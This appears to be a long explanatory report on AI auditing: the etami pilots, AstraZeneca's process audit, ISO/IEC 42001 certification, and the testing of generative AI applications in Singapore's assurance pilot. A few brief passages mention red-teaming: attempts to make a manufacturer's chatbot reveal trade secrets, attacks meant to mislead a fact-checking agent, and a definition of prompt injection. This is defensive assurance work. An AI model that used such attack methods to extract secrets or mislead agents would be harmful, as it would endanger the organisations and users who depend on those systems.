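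The earlier ethical work used embedded ethics, in which ethicists and social scientists study a project from within through interviews, observation and focus groups. They aim to understand how the research relates to society, not to audit or certify anything. A team can therefore think carefully about ethics and still have few records for an auditor to examine.

Most recommendations were about creating those records. The team should specify its data and model management precisely and check the quality of both in every round of development. The auditor could supply documentation templates, adapted from existing ones for datasets and models, and the team should keep each version. The project also needed to show explicitly that it complied with the GDPR, because the module collects patients' facial expressions, gestures and skeleton data.

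The appendix describes GARMI's goals, users and surroundings, but marks the entire model and deployment phases as "not applicable at this stage". For the model, that wording is misleading because a reader could take it to mean that there was nothing to check. The pain response depends on a model, and the same appendix mentions success rates from testing and validation. In the main text, Benbouzid and colleagues more clearly describe the relevant data and models as "not yet accessible".

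The appendix also reports that the team specifies its data after each stage of learning, validation and testing. This appears to conflict with the lifecycle model's rule that teams should specify before they build, but the auditors do not comment on it.

The auditors planned to emphasise diversity, non-discrimination and fairness in later rounds, once there was enough evidence. That was reasonable, but fairness and safety are closely connected in this module. A stroke, for example, can change how a face expresses pain. If the algorithm misses pain more often in some patients, their exercises are more likely to continue when they should stop. The paper gives no error rate for pain detection and no acceptable limit for missed cases.

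### What the auditors learned

The first lesson is to check whether a system can be audited before planning the audit, but Benbouzid and colleagues list no criteria for this.

*AuditMAI* (2024), a proposal for continuous AI auditing, defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant artefacts for answering concrete audit questions. By this definition, a system can be auditable for one question and not for another. An auditor could look at the screen to check whether the calibration tool displayed uncertainty, but checking whether engineers relied on the tool too much required a log that did not exist.

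Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from transparency (how much information about a system is available) and from explainability (whether people can understand how it works). The calibration tool, for example, showed its users a detailed trace of what it had done, so the auditors called it transparent, but they could not report how the developers had specified or trained the model.

Auditors should also ask why a record is missing, because the remedy depends on the reason. The supplier had lost access to some development data and models, and an archive would have prevented that loss. It had never logged engineers' choices but could start at any time. GARMI's team was at an earlier stage and mainly needed to know which records to keep.

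Another lesson is that the depth of an audit should depend on the risk. Benbouzid and colleagues name the sector, the level of automation and the threat to privacy as factors in that risk. Some audits need only light fieldwork by someone with a basic knowledge of machine learning. In others, the auditor has to look deeper into the system or design a tailored set of tests. In the most demanding audits, auditors would work alongside developers through every phase of the project, in a slightly adversarial role. Benbouzid and colleagues would reserve this approach for high-risk applications because it would be expensive.

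They do not specify how deep an audit should go at each level of risk, or where the calibration tool belongs. The conflicting descriptions of the tool's safety affect how it should be audited. A review of documents might be enough for a "non-safety critical" tool, but the auditor should insist on testing the model if a bad recommendation could lead to an accident.

The last lesson is to start early, because evidence can be lost as a project progresses. Some of it had gone by the time auditors reached the nearly finished calibration tool, while GARMI's team could still decide what to record. Benbouzid and colleagues claim that early audits are also cheaper, but they give no cost figures and do not compare early and late audits of the same system. An early auditor also has little to test, so the GARMI audit could improve the team's plans for keeping records but could not establish whether the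 vision module worked.

### How much weight the two pilots can bear

The pilots show that an auditor and a development team can use the lifecycle map to find gaps in documentation and oversight. They are weak evidence that the procedure finds faults in models, because there were only two cases and the paper reports no test results for either model. The auditors' most specific finding, that the calibration tool kept no record of engineers' choices, did not require access to the model.

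The auditors and auditees also belonged to the same consortium. Slides by van der Smagt (2020), who led etami with Benbouzid, list third-party assessment and avoiding conflicts of interest among the project's aims. But MIRMI's *etami*, a page from the TUM institute that develops GARMI, describes etami as a body that supports and represents its members in developing and deploying trustworthy AI. Abdeldjallil Naceri, one of the paper's nine authors, works at that institute.

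The paper does not state which authors acted as auditors. It defines an examination by a "related organisation" with internal information as a second-party audit, and warns that such audits may involve a conflict of interest in exposing weaknesses. The findings could still be correct, and the auditors did criticise both systems, but readers cannot tell whether an outsider would have pressed harder for the missing model information.

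The paper also does not report whether either organisation followed the recommendations, although the procedure makes the auditor responsible for ensuring that they do. Neither etami nor the two organisations appear to have published a second round, and no independent team seems to have repeated the audits. Comparable cases are also scarce, as robots feature in only four (6.9%) of the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed.

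GARMI's developers later built a data recorder that logs all interactions with the robot so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. The recorder resembles what the auditors wanted, and Naceri co-wrote the 2023 paper about it. But TUM's *Robotics in nursing care* attributes the recorder to a separate project on responsible robotics and does not mention the audit.

There is still time for further audit rounds. In January 2026 the university presented a new version of GARMI designed specifically for care, and the next step is to make it safe for care facilities and homes (TUM, 2026). The developers aim to have the robot ready for nursing care, with its first capabilities, in six to ten years, but cannot yet give a certification date, according to MIRMI's undated *The most frequently asked questions about Geriatronics and GARMI*.

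Etami's members also studied 125 incidents involving AI systems already in use. Science of Intelligence reports that a sector's existing problems tended to carry over into its use of AI. Such findings could help an auditor choose questions, but the study did not test the audit procedure.

Two of the pilots' authors, Laura Lucaj and Patrick van der Smagt, later worked on the problem of missing records. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers documentation templates for data, models and applications. Each version of a document serves as a fixed record of the system at that time, which would help an auditor reconstruct earlier stages of a project such as the calibration tool.

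They tried the templates on a dataset of skin tones, a system for construction site safety and a model that extracts people's silhouettes from photographs. The silhouette example includes a kind of result missing from the etami pilots: the model worked about equally well across genders and skin tones, but its performance differed detectably by body shape. The difference was small, but errors can grow as they pass through a larger system, so the documentation gives developers reason to test the whole system as well.

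Lucaj and colleagues also interviewed 15 people, including developers, managers and legal researchers, about the templates. Several found them too long for someone working on a single task, or worried about entering the same information twice. The interviews suggested that developers would mostly record what their tools could log automatically as they wrote code.

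## What can an audit of a company's procedures show?

The etami auditors set out to examine two particular systems and found that many of the records they needed did not exist. An auditor can also examine how a company builds, buys and supervises AI in general. The drug company AstraZeneca commissioned such an audit in the last quarter of 2021. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent the audit.

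AstraZeneca employed over 76,000 people at the time. It used AI to help discover drugs, analyse medical images and prioritise reports of side effects. In November 2020 its board had published five principles: the company's use of data and AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. These principles went beyond existing law and served as the audit criteria.

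Staff broke each principle into more concrete statements, but some were still hard to audit. Under fairness, for example, the company promised to "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets". An auditor can check whether a team made an effort, but no dataset could clearly break this promise. Lam and colleagues would probably reject it as a criterion, since they want every criterion to allow an unambiguous opinion.

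AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the work and an outside firm carried it out. The researchers describe the firm only as a leading professional services firm because a non-disclosure agreement kept them from naming it. The auditors reviewed the company's overall structures and processes. For a closer look at selected projects that built or used AI, they interviewed the people in charge and reviewed sample documents. They did not review any code or datasets in detail, and they ran no technical tests. This puzzled one participant, who told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

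### How far to trust the account

Mökander and Floridi studied the organisation from inside, using participant observation. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents, and watched both the company's preparations and the sessions in which the auditors questioned staff. They also interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, some more than once, and took notes instead of recording. They found interviewees by snowballing, in which early contacts lead to later ones. This method can miss people who have little to do with the first contacts, such as staff who had never heard of the principles.

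AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship at Oxford, although the university administered the money. This relationship gave the researchers access to the company. They disclose the relationship and acknowledge that such ties can create pressure to report what the company wants to hear.

They also wrote a companion paper, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, with three AstraZeneca employees who had led the work on AI governance. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022) describe themselves there as a team that helped to guide the roll-out, though a footnote describes the two academics as observers. The three employees also commented on drafts of the audit study.

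The study is therefore most credible where it reports several things that the company would have preferred not to advertise. Its favourable conclusions about the value of such audits need more caution. Mökander and Floridi also did not try to measure whether the audit changed how any AI system behaved, and did not publish the auditor's report or its verdict on any project.

### Deciding what counted as AI

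Before anyone could audit AstraZeneca's use of AI, the company had to decide which of its systems the principles covered. The internal audit department worried that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed. Some managers and statisticians in IT and research worried that a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used safely for years. One manager denied doing any AI projects and said the team did large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques.

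This objection was reasonable, because the line between statistics and machine learning is blurred. But if each manager decides what counts as AI, a team can avoid the audit by describing its work differently.

The company kept its high-level definition loose and let each business area refine it. Its guidance for developers listed the capabilities of systems that fell under the principles, with examples. An automated statistical test that informs decisions about people, such as which arm of a clinical trial a patient joins, was in scope, but a statistical test that a researcher runs while analysing data was not. The technique could be the same in both cases, so the examples distinguished systems by their effect on people.

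Mökander and colleagues explain that a company has to trade off precision, ease of use and generality when it defines a scope. A list of examples, for instance, is easy to apply to similar cases, but staff have to use their judgement for everything else. The researchers report that the company spent "countless meetings" on striking the balance.

Systems in scope then received a low, medium or high risk rating, and higher ratings brought more oversight. The rating depended on the kinds of risk a system posed to people and the company, and on how far it made decisions without human judgement.

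### Who chose the projects

Defining scope by example helped a manager decide about a single system, but it did not give the company a list of all its systems. Mökander and Floridi write that without such a list, the auditors depended on the business to identify and select the projects for in-depth review.

This is a serious limitation even if nobody meant to hide anything. A manager asked to suggest a project will tend to think of one with a cooperative team and tidy files. The manager will not suggest a system that nobody regards as AI, and that system may have the least oversight.

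An invented example shows how much the method of selection matters. Suppose a company has 40 AI projects, 10 of which have inadequate records, and the auditors have time to review five. If they choose at random, they have a 78% chance of including at least one project with inadequate records. If managers choose the five, the auditors may see none of those projects, and they cannot calculate how likely that was.

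Five projects are a small sample, even when chosen at random. If all five had adequate records, the auditors could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 18 of the 40 projects had inadequate ones. If the business had chosen the five, the auditors could conclude nothing reliable about the other 35.

A company preparing for an audit should first build an inventory of its machine learning projects and let the auditor pick some of them. If there is no time for that, the auditor could search purchasing records and software budgets for systems that nobody mentioned. The auditor's report should state who chose the cases, since readers will otherwise assume they are typical.

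### Different ideas of risk

AstraZeneca's business areas work independently, and each could develop its own way of governing AI as long as it followed the shared principles. The research division built many of its own systems and had a central office to manage its data. The commercial division mostly used analytics software to support sales, and its analysis was largely decentralised.

The audit showed that the two divisions also understood "risk" differently. Researchers, many of whom worked with patients or patient data, thought of harm to patients, while commercial staff usually thought of financial or contractual risk. One interviewee said that data protection colleagues immediately thought of privacy breaches when they heard "AI ethics". Two managers could therefore both call a system "low-risk" and mean different things, which matters when the rating determines how much oversight the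 system gets.

Mökander and Floridi suggest separating two tasks. In compliance assurance, the auditor compares the work with existing laws and regulations, and should use the same procedure in every business area. In risk assurance, the auditor asks open-ended questions about how a system works, and should adapt them to how each area understands risk.

The companion paper gives somewhat different advice. Mökander and colleagues point out that regulations vary between countries and sectors, so holding a whole multinational to one compliance standard may not be feasible. They think every part of the company should instead face a harmonised risk audit, in which local managers can justify their own choices.

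The two recommendations are compatible if auditors ask everyone the same basic questions and accept that good answers will differ. AstraZeneca's auditors did something similar, using one control objective for the whole company and different methods of checking it. But if an audit adapts too much to each unit, a sales team could give a thoughtful account of its contractual risks and never mention the people its software affects. The auditor should therefore ask every unit about harm to people, even those that do not raise it.

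Systems bought from outside vendors caused a further problem. The auditors asked how teams had collected, cleaned and processed their training data, but neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see a vendor's data or procedures. One participant had tried and failed to get access to a partner's data. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company holds only its own systems to its principles, it may end up outsourcing sensitive projects. They recommend adding ethical criteria to the existing purchasing process. An auditor can check that process without seeing the vendor's data.

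### What the audit cost

The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, equivalent to three or four people working full-time. Mökander and Floridi call it relatively light-touch, and it included no technical tests of individual models. They warn that the total number of hours is approximate, and they do not separate the auditors' hours from those of the company's staff or report the auditor's fee.

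Most of the effort came before the audit. About four full-time staff coordinated AI governance at AstraZeneca during 2020 and 2021. If all four worked on it throughout both years, that was about eight person-years, compared with roughly one for the audit. The company took over six months to formulate its principles and another year to embed them, and parts of the organisation were still unaware of the compliance document at the time of the audit. A company with no principles or procedures can therefore expect an audit to take less work than setting them up.

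The paper cites a European Commission estimate that certifying one AI system under the planned AI Act would cost €16,800 to €23,000 on average, which critics considered too low. At an assumed €50 an hour, AstraZeneca's 2,000 hours would cost €100,000, or between four and six times as much. But the two costs are not directly comparable, because AstraZeneca's auditors reviewed the governance of the whole company and did not certify any system.

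Like Benbouzid and colleagues, Mökander and Floridi argue that companies save money by finding problems early. They cite a finding that a software bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix during testing than during design. This is weak support for the AstraZeneca audit in particular, because the auditors did not look for bugs and nobody measured whether better procedures later saved the company money.

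### The case for examining procedures

A process audit requires less access to proprietary code and data than testing does, which makes it easier for a company to agree. The results can also improve systems that do not exist yet. If the auditor finds that no project has to check for bias, for example, the company can add a rule that can improve every later project, rather than only repairing one biased model.

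An auditor who talks to people can also find faults outside the model, such as the unread Sunday messages in the invented clinic example.

AstraZeneca's auditors asked open-ended questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair or robust, instead of using a yes-or-no checklist. According to Mökander and Floridi, the audit was most fruitful when the auditors and the company's experts discussed different ways of measuring a model's properties. One auditor said the best information came from listening to the answers and asking follow-up questions. But a second auditor would have a different conversation, so it is hard to compare one unit or year with another.

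Because an audit was coming, managers also discussed the principles with their teams, and business areas developed procedures to show that they followed them. This may have been the audit's most useful effect, but it complicates the findings because the auditors saw the company after months of preparation. Teams might stop following procedures they wrote for the audit when they next get busy. Some interviewees also worried about how much attention the preparation was taking.

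Process audits are most limited in what they can show about the systems themselves. Mökander and Floridi conclude that such audits are "fundamentally unable" to produce verifiable claims about the effects of self-learning systems that change along with their surroundings. The problem seems to extend to models that never change after launch. An auditor who only reads documents can report that the team measured such a model's error rate, but cannot confirm that the team measured it correctly.

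The table sets out what an audit like AstraZeneca's can support. The claims are illustrative and are not the auditor's findings.

| Claim | Does the audit support it? | What else the auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a rule that high-risk systems need a review | Yes, from the documents | Nothing |
| Staff know the rule | Only for the people interviewed | Interviews or a survey with staff chosen at random |
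| The selected projects followed the rule | Yes, if their records are genuine | Independent traces, such as dated minutes of the review |
| All the company's projects followed the rule | No | An inventory, and a sample chosen by the auditor |
| A supplier trained its model on suitable data | No | Access to the supplier's data or records |
| A model works equally well for different patients | No | A technical test on data from those patients |
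| Using the system is good for patients | No | Evidence of outcomes over time |

The third row deserves the most attention from auditors because they can strengthen it with little effort. The AstraZeneca audit relied on management representation, meaning what managers said and the documents they supplied. An auditor who hears that a board reviews every high-risk system can ask for the minutes of one review, then ask the project team what they changed as a result. If nobody can name a change, the review may be mainly a formality.

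### Certificates for AI management systems

AstraZeneca wrote the principles its auditors used, so the results could not show how it compared with other companies. Verma and colleagues observe that existing frameworks for AI auditing also differ in scope, metrics and method. Since December 2023, companies have been able to use a shared set of criteria in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems.

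According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), an accredited body audits the company, and the certificate is typically valid for three years, with a surveillance audit every year. The company must assess its risks, as well as the impact of any system that could greatly affect people or society. But the standard does not define which risks are high or unacceptable. That depends on the context, contracts or the law, so two certified companies could draw the line in different places, much as AstraZeneca's divisions did.

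Recent research on the standard mostly confirms the limits that Mökander and Floridi described. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a paper on AI that controls physical machines, notes that a certificate does not establish that a deployed machine is safe or secure. It proposes adding a separate diagnosis of the system to each audit finding, without changing the finding, and applies this method to a past incident involving a Cruise robotaxi.

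*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also objects that an audit under ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether management processes exist but not what the staff involved understand. A project could have all the required documents even if nobody on the team can explain them. AstraZeneca's auditors were better placed to notice such a problem because they could ask follow-up questions, though only in the projects they saw.

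*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that a company with a certified management system does not automatically comply with the EU's AI Act. It contrasts the management system standard with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer for assessing individual applications on qualities such as fairness and reliability.

However, assessing an individual application also depends on the people who develop it. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) describes a trial certification of a system that no longer had an active development team. Nobody could fill the gaps in its documentation or improve the system, so the trial became a one-off evaluation.

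Some evidence suggests that companies benefit from adopting the standard. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, cites studies in logistics and clinical settings that report gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust. Reputation and trust could improve even if the company's AI systems stayed the same, so these results do not show that certification makes systems safer. *CORTEX* also notes that the standard provides no way to score the risk of a particular system.

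Companies can limit the extra work. According to *TVS Sidekick* (2025), TVS SCS UK, which runs an AI assistant, started by mapping the standard's requirements to its existing management systems, especially the one for information security. Mökander and Floridi recommend the same approach, because staff tend to see procedures that duplicate existing ones as unnecessary.

BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), which describes the 2025 rules for certifiers, calls certification a new market that needs specific competence criteria for auditors. The rules include a mandatory annex on audit time and cover sampling across a company's sites, two matters that AstraZeneca and its auditor had to settle for themselves. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reports that by late November 2025 the UK's accreditation service, which checks the certifiers, had accredited BSI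 as its first body for the standard.

Readers of a certificate should check what it covers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certification in November 2024 for four named services, including the transcription tool Amazon Transcribe. A year later it reported that its first surveillance audit had ended with no findings, meaning that the auditor found no failure to meet the standard in how AWS manages those services. The result does not show how often Transcribe mishears a speaker with a strong accent, and it does not cover Amazon's other AI products.

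ISO's rules offer a way to connect the two kinds of evidence. They allow a certifier of AI products to use a company's management-system certificate as part of a product's assessment, to avoid checking the same things twice. The certifier could then concentrate on what the first auditor did not examine, including how well the product works.

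## What happens when outside firms test applications already in use?

Unlike AstraZeneca's auditors, who examined procedures and ran no technical tests, the outside firms in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot only ran tests. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the pilot in February 2025. By May, 17 deployers and 16 testing firms had joined. All the applications used generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other content.

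Most work on AI safety concerns foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build their products. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* (2025) focuses on whether the whole application is reliable. A bank's chatbot can fail even if the underlying model is good, for example because the software gives the model the wrong document.

### Rules and participants

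The AI Verify Foundation set five ground rules:

- The application had to use at least one large language model (LLM), which generates text in response to a written prompt, or a model that also handles images or sound.
- It had to be live or intended to go live, which ruled out experiments.
- The exercise had to consist of technical testing, not a check of compliance with procedures.
- The tester had to examine the application and not just the foundation model.
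- The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

Because of the last rule, these tests count as third-party audits in the broad sense, though their scope was narrow. Some deployers and testing firms found each other, and the foundation matched the rest. Five of the 17 "deployers" had built products for their business clients to use, so the label was a loose one.

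The organisers' chart shows nine of the 17 applications in production, seven in beta or open only to selected users, and one still in testing. In the text, they count the seven limited releases as live, which gives 16 "live in production". Nine is the safer figure for applications in full use, since selected users may not ask the strange questions that the public does.

Ten applications served specialist staff, two served all staff and five served customers or citizens. Twelve of the applications had a person in the workflow, such as a bank employee who reads a drafted email before sending it. So the pilot mostly covered tools whose mistakes an employee had a chance to catch.

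### Four choices in designing a test

The AI Verify Foundation divides test design into four choices: the risks to test, a metric for each, the data to feed into the application, and an evaluator (the person or tool that scores the output). Most pairs combined several options.

| Choice | Number of applications |
|---|---|
| Risk | Inaccuracy 15, breach of rules specific to the use 9, unsafe content 9, damage to reputation 5, unfair bias 5, security 3, improper disclosure of data 3, too little transparency for users 1 |
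| Metric | No counts, only examples from six deployers |
| Test data | Simulated scenarios 10, data made for the use case 9, red-teaming 7, ready-made benchmarks 5 |
| Evaluator | LLM 13 or 14, human 13 or 14, fixed rules 9 or 10, measures of similarity between texts 5, smaller model 4 |

The evaluator figures are ranges because the counts in the organisers' text and table differ by one. According to the text, the most common choice of test data is data made for the use case, but simulated scenarios rank first in the chart.

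Each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it. Fourtitude, which makes a customer service chatbot for Malaysian public services and utilities, worried about offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. MIND Interview, which makes a tool for screening job candidates, worried about unfair bias. Some pairs of deployers and testers started from a comprehensive list of risks and rated each one. Others asked what mattered to the deployer and the people affected, which was often faster, but they might have to justify their choices later.

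The pairs then tested only some of these risks within the pilot's short schedule. The organisers' chart shows 15 cases where a deployer gave a risk high priority but nobody tested it. A deployer usually knows its own business best, but it can miss a risk, as happened in the clinic example, where the specification left out language. Anyone told that an outside firm has tested an application should therefore ask which risks the firm didn't test.

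**Metrics.** A metric's name often doesn't show exactly what testers chose to measure. Many testers measure "faithfulness", or how well an answer fits the documents the application retrieved. This can mean that the documents support everything in the answer, or only that nothing in them contradicts it. If a document gives only a lounge's opening time and the chatbot adds that the lounge serves breakfast, the answer fails under the first definition but passes under the second.

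Changi Airport's chatbot raised a similar problem. Its testers measured false refusals as the percentage of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered. In an invented example, travellers ask 1,000 questions that the chatbot should answer and 200 that it should refuse, and it refuses 20 of the first group and 180 of the second. The false refusal rate is 10%, because 20 of the 200 refusals were wrong, but the chatbot refused only 2% of the questions it should have answered, which may matter more to the airport.

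Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or generating suitable test data, by far the most common difficulty. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts with expected answers, helped with general risks such as toxic content. They could not show whether a bank's chatbot answers correctly from the bank's own handbook, because no public benchmark contains questions about that handbook. Few deployers had usable historical data, and none could use live production data during the pilot.

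Testers therefore made much of the data themselves. For the airport, Guardrails AI invented types of traveller with the help of business staff, then used an LLM to write large numbers of questions as those travellers might ask them. Resaro took 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant and introduced missing values and wrong numbers. Verify AI had an LLM write questions from the document behind a road safety chatbot. These questions are only partly realistic because the document always contains the answer, so they do not test what the chatbot tells a driver who asks about something the document leaves out.

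Other testers used red-teaming, which means trying to make an application misbehave. Vulcan, for instance, tried to get a manufacturer's internal chatbot to reveal trade secrets.

Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases because the pairs had spent so much of their time deciding what to test. A tester who runs 300 randomly chosen cases and sees no failure can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A chatbot that answers 5,000 questions a day could therefore still fail almost 50 times a day.

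Rare failures take far more test cases to find. In a guest article in the organisers' report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI estimates that it takes about 10,000 prompts to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers. The correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 random prompts, the chance of seeing such a failure is only 63%. The higher number strengthens Mohiuddin's argument that testers should look for likely trouble spots instead of testing at random.

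Human experts are usually the best judges of an answer, but they are too slow to read thousands of answers. Fixed rules cost little to run and work well for checking a date or an amount. Most testers asked another LLM to judge questions such as whether a summary was complete or a reply was culturally appropriate.

An LLM judge also makes mistakes. Suppose an application gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. The judge fails 40 of the wrong answers and 38 of the 950 good ones. It reports a failure rate of 7.8% instead of 5%, and nearly half of its reported failures are false alarms. Human reviewers need to read a sample of both the failed and the passed answers, because if they read only the failed ones, they can remove the false alarms but will never see the ten wrong answers that the judge passed.

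The AI Verify Foundation asks testers who use an LLM judge to write its instructions carefully, compare its verdicts extensively with those of human experts, and keep watching for failures that might otherwise go unnoticed. It also asks them to explain the judge's limits to the managers responsible for the application. Leigh Bates of the consultancy PwC adds that a judge may be biased if it comes from the same family of models as the application, although PwC had not seen this in its own assessments.

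Sometimes experts first have to agree on what counts as a mistake. Knovel Engineering tested an office assistant for HTX, a Singapore government agency. The assistant often drew conclusions that its source documents did not state. In its account of the case, the AI Verify Foundation (2025) notes that it is hard to tell a valuable inference from a problematic hallucination, meaning something the model has made up.

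### Checking the steps in a hospital's report summariser

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, had built an application that summarises reports on colonoscopies and the tissue removed during them. An LLM extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of a patient's polyps, and recommends follow-up according to an American guideline. The hospital hoped to use the application widely without staff having to check every summary.

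The hospital chose two risks to test: wrong facts or recommendations, and departures from the guideline. It had been scoring summaries with an off-the-shelf metric and, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), worried that the scores might not match expert judgement. Such metrics may give every fact equal weight, even though a wrong polyp count can make a summary useless.

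SoftServe, a consulting company, designed the tests with the hospital. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised historical reports, and its medical experts recorded the correct facts and recommendation for each. The hospital also changed the prompt so that the application would list the eight facts in a fixed format, which made automatic comparison possible. SoftServe was therefore testing a slightly different version from the original.

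SoftServe then checked the application's output without using an LLM judge. It wrote scripts to compare the application's facts and recommendation with those of the experts. It also turned the guideline into code to check whether the recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted.

Checking the steps separately showed that in some cases the recommendation was right even though at least one of the facts behind it was wrong. Suppose, to simplify, that a guideline calls for an early repeat examination if a patient has either a large polyp or many polyps. If a patient has both and the application miscounts the polyps, its recommendation will still be correct. If another patient has many small polyps, the same mistake could delay an examination they need.

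A tester who checks only the recommendations would count the first patient as a success. Checking the facts too also helps the tester see what to fix, since a fault in reading reports needs a different fix from a fault in applying the guideline. These checks take more work, and the organisers recommend them mainly for high-stakes uses.

The tests had faults too. SoftServe's code did not cover some unusual cases in the guideline. A planned check of whether the experts' answers were consistent did not take place during the pilot. SoftServe also concluded that extracting one fact at a time was much more accurate than the application's method of extracting all eight at once. But it had used the one-at-a-time method to prepare the reference answers, and the case study does not explain how it compared the two methods.

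The hospital and SoftServe spent around 30 hours on the whole exercise and concluded that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones. They kept the results confidential. Even if the application had made, for example, 95 correct recommendations out of 100, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, which is a wide range for a tool meant to work without a person checking each case.

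### Attacking a fact-checking agent

CheckMate, a volunteer-run group, lets people send suspicious messages, pictures or links to its WhatsApp service. Its application is an AI agent, meaning the LLM decides which steps to take. It can search the web, visit pages and scan links until it is confident enough to write a report, which it condenses into a short note for the user.

The British testing firm Advai tested whether the agent was accurate in normal use and whether an attacker could mislead it, shut it down or make it produce harmful content. CheckMate gave Advai access through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, so that the tests would not disrupt the live service. They agreed to judge the system by its inputs and outputs rather than test each component separately. Advai also had traces, which are records of the steps the agent took.

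AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025) describes Advai's tests of CheckMate's agent. Advai started with 450 benchmark prompts. Its experts then wrote 386 more, and an LLM generated 380 variations, which Advai ran repeatedly for a total of 1,112 queries. Repeating a prompt matters because an LLM can respond differently to the same input. The benchmarks were a weak guide to the system's robustness. CheckMate had restricted what the agent could do and added steps to review its inputs and outputs, so it behaved differently from the general-purpose models for which people design benchmarks.

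The agent was resilient to a variety of attacks, due more to the system's design than to the choice of LLM, according to the case study, which includes no success rates. Knowing how the agent passed work from one step to the next had helped Advai improve its attacks. Scammers could use the same information, so CheckMate had to be careful about how much of the design it made public.

Advai spent 137 hours on the work, 115 of them on human evaluation. CheckMate's volunteers also gave significant time, which the case study does not count.

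### Getting access to the application

Ten testers used their own testing platforms, but the pilot was too short for most to install them inside a deployer's network. According to the AI Verify Foundation, they could still use a platform from outside if the application had an API or if the deployer could export anonymised records of inputs and outputs. In at least two cases, the deployer gave the tester access to a staging environment, a copy of the application separate from the one real users see.

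Each type of access limits the findings differently. A tester with an API can choose the inputs, but a slow connection limits how many. A tester with exported records sees real behaviour but cannot try new inputs, and the deployer may have chosen which records to export. A staging copy is safe to attack, but it may lack the live system's data or settings.

Five pairs reported problems with API access, speed or performance. Five reported problems with confidentiality, privacy or security, which sometimes kept testers from seeing data, the application's instructions or the application itself. Four could not trace what happened inside the application in enough detail, four struggled to get time with the deployer's experts, and three could not get consistent results from repeated tests.

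Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, although a few needed hundreds. That is far less than the 2,000 hours of the AstraZeneca audit, but each pair examined only some of the risks of one application.

### Results that the organisers did not see

IMDA and the foundation wanted to learn how deployers saw their risks, how testers designed and ran the tests, and what both found difficult. They did not ask for the test results. This probably made companies more willing to take part, but it also means the pilot cannot establish how well the 17 applications performed, how many had serious faults, or whether anyone repaired them.

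The organisers based their advice on what participants told them, and participants had their own interests. Testers could use the pilot to attract customers and did not want to reveal their methods. Deployers did not want to expose the design of their applications. The advice on practical matters is still credible because several pairs reported the same difficulties and had little reason to invent them.

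The pilot also does not show whether two testers would reach the same verdict. Participants wanted standards to ensure that they would. Two applications had two testing firms each, but the airport's two firms did different work, with one attacking the chatbot and the other simulating ordinary travellers.

### From pilot to sandbox

On 7 July 2025 the organisers turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. "Sandbox" refers to a protected space for trying things out, but the programme provides no software environment of its own, and testing takes place on the deployer's or the tester's systems.

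AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) sets out the terms for taking part. Results stay confidential between the deployer and the tester, but both must publish an account of their methods and difficulties. Regulators may observe unless the participant objects, and they are not expected to give assurance that an application complies with the rules. Testers may charge for their work, particularly if they have already done a free test, and IMDA was working towards paying part of the deployer's costs. According to the foundation's page *AI Assurance*, deployers and testers now choose each other through commercial discussions and have three months to finish the tests and the case study.

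AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026. These probably include the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. Fourtitude returned to have a customer service chatbot tested by a different firm, Dynamo AI, which looked at political and royal sensitivities as well as religious and racial ones. Neither these results nor the pilot's are public. Comparing them might have shown whether the product had improved or whether the two firms' methods agreed.

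In January 2026, after consulting more than 60 companies, IMDA released version 1.0 of a voluntary guide to testing applications built on LLMs. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) names the pilot as a rich source for the guide. In October IMDA announced the first five testing firms to receive accreditation, all of which had been testers in the pilot: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) explains that the accreditation scheme assesses a firm's competence, track record, capacity to deliver and finances. The scheme does not certify the applications that the firm tests.

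### Testing agents

Only three applications in the pilot used an LLM to direct an agent's work. Siew (2025) reports in *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections* that IMDA wanted more such applications in the sandbox, along with tests for data leaks and prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. Two of the 13 applications in the 2026 group were explicitly built around agents or used them in their workflow.

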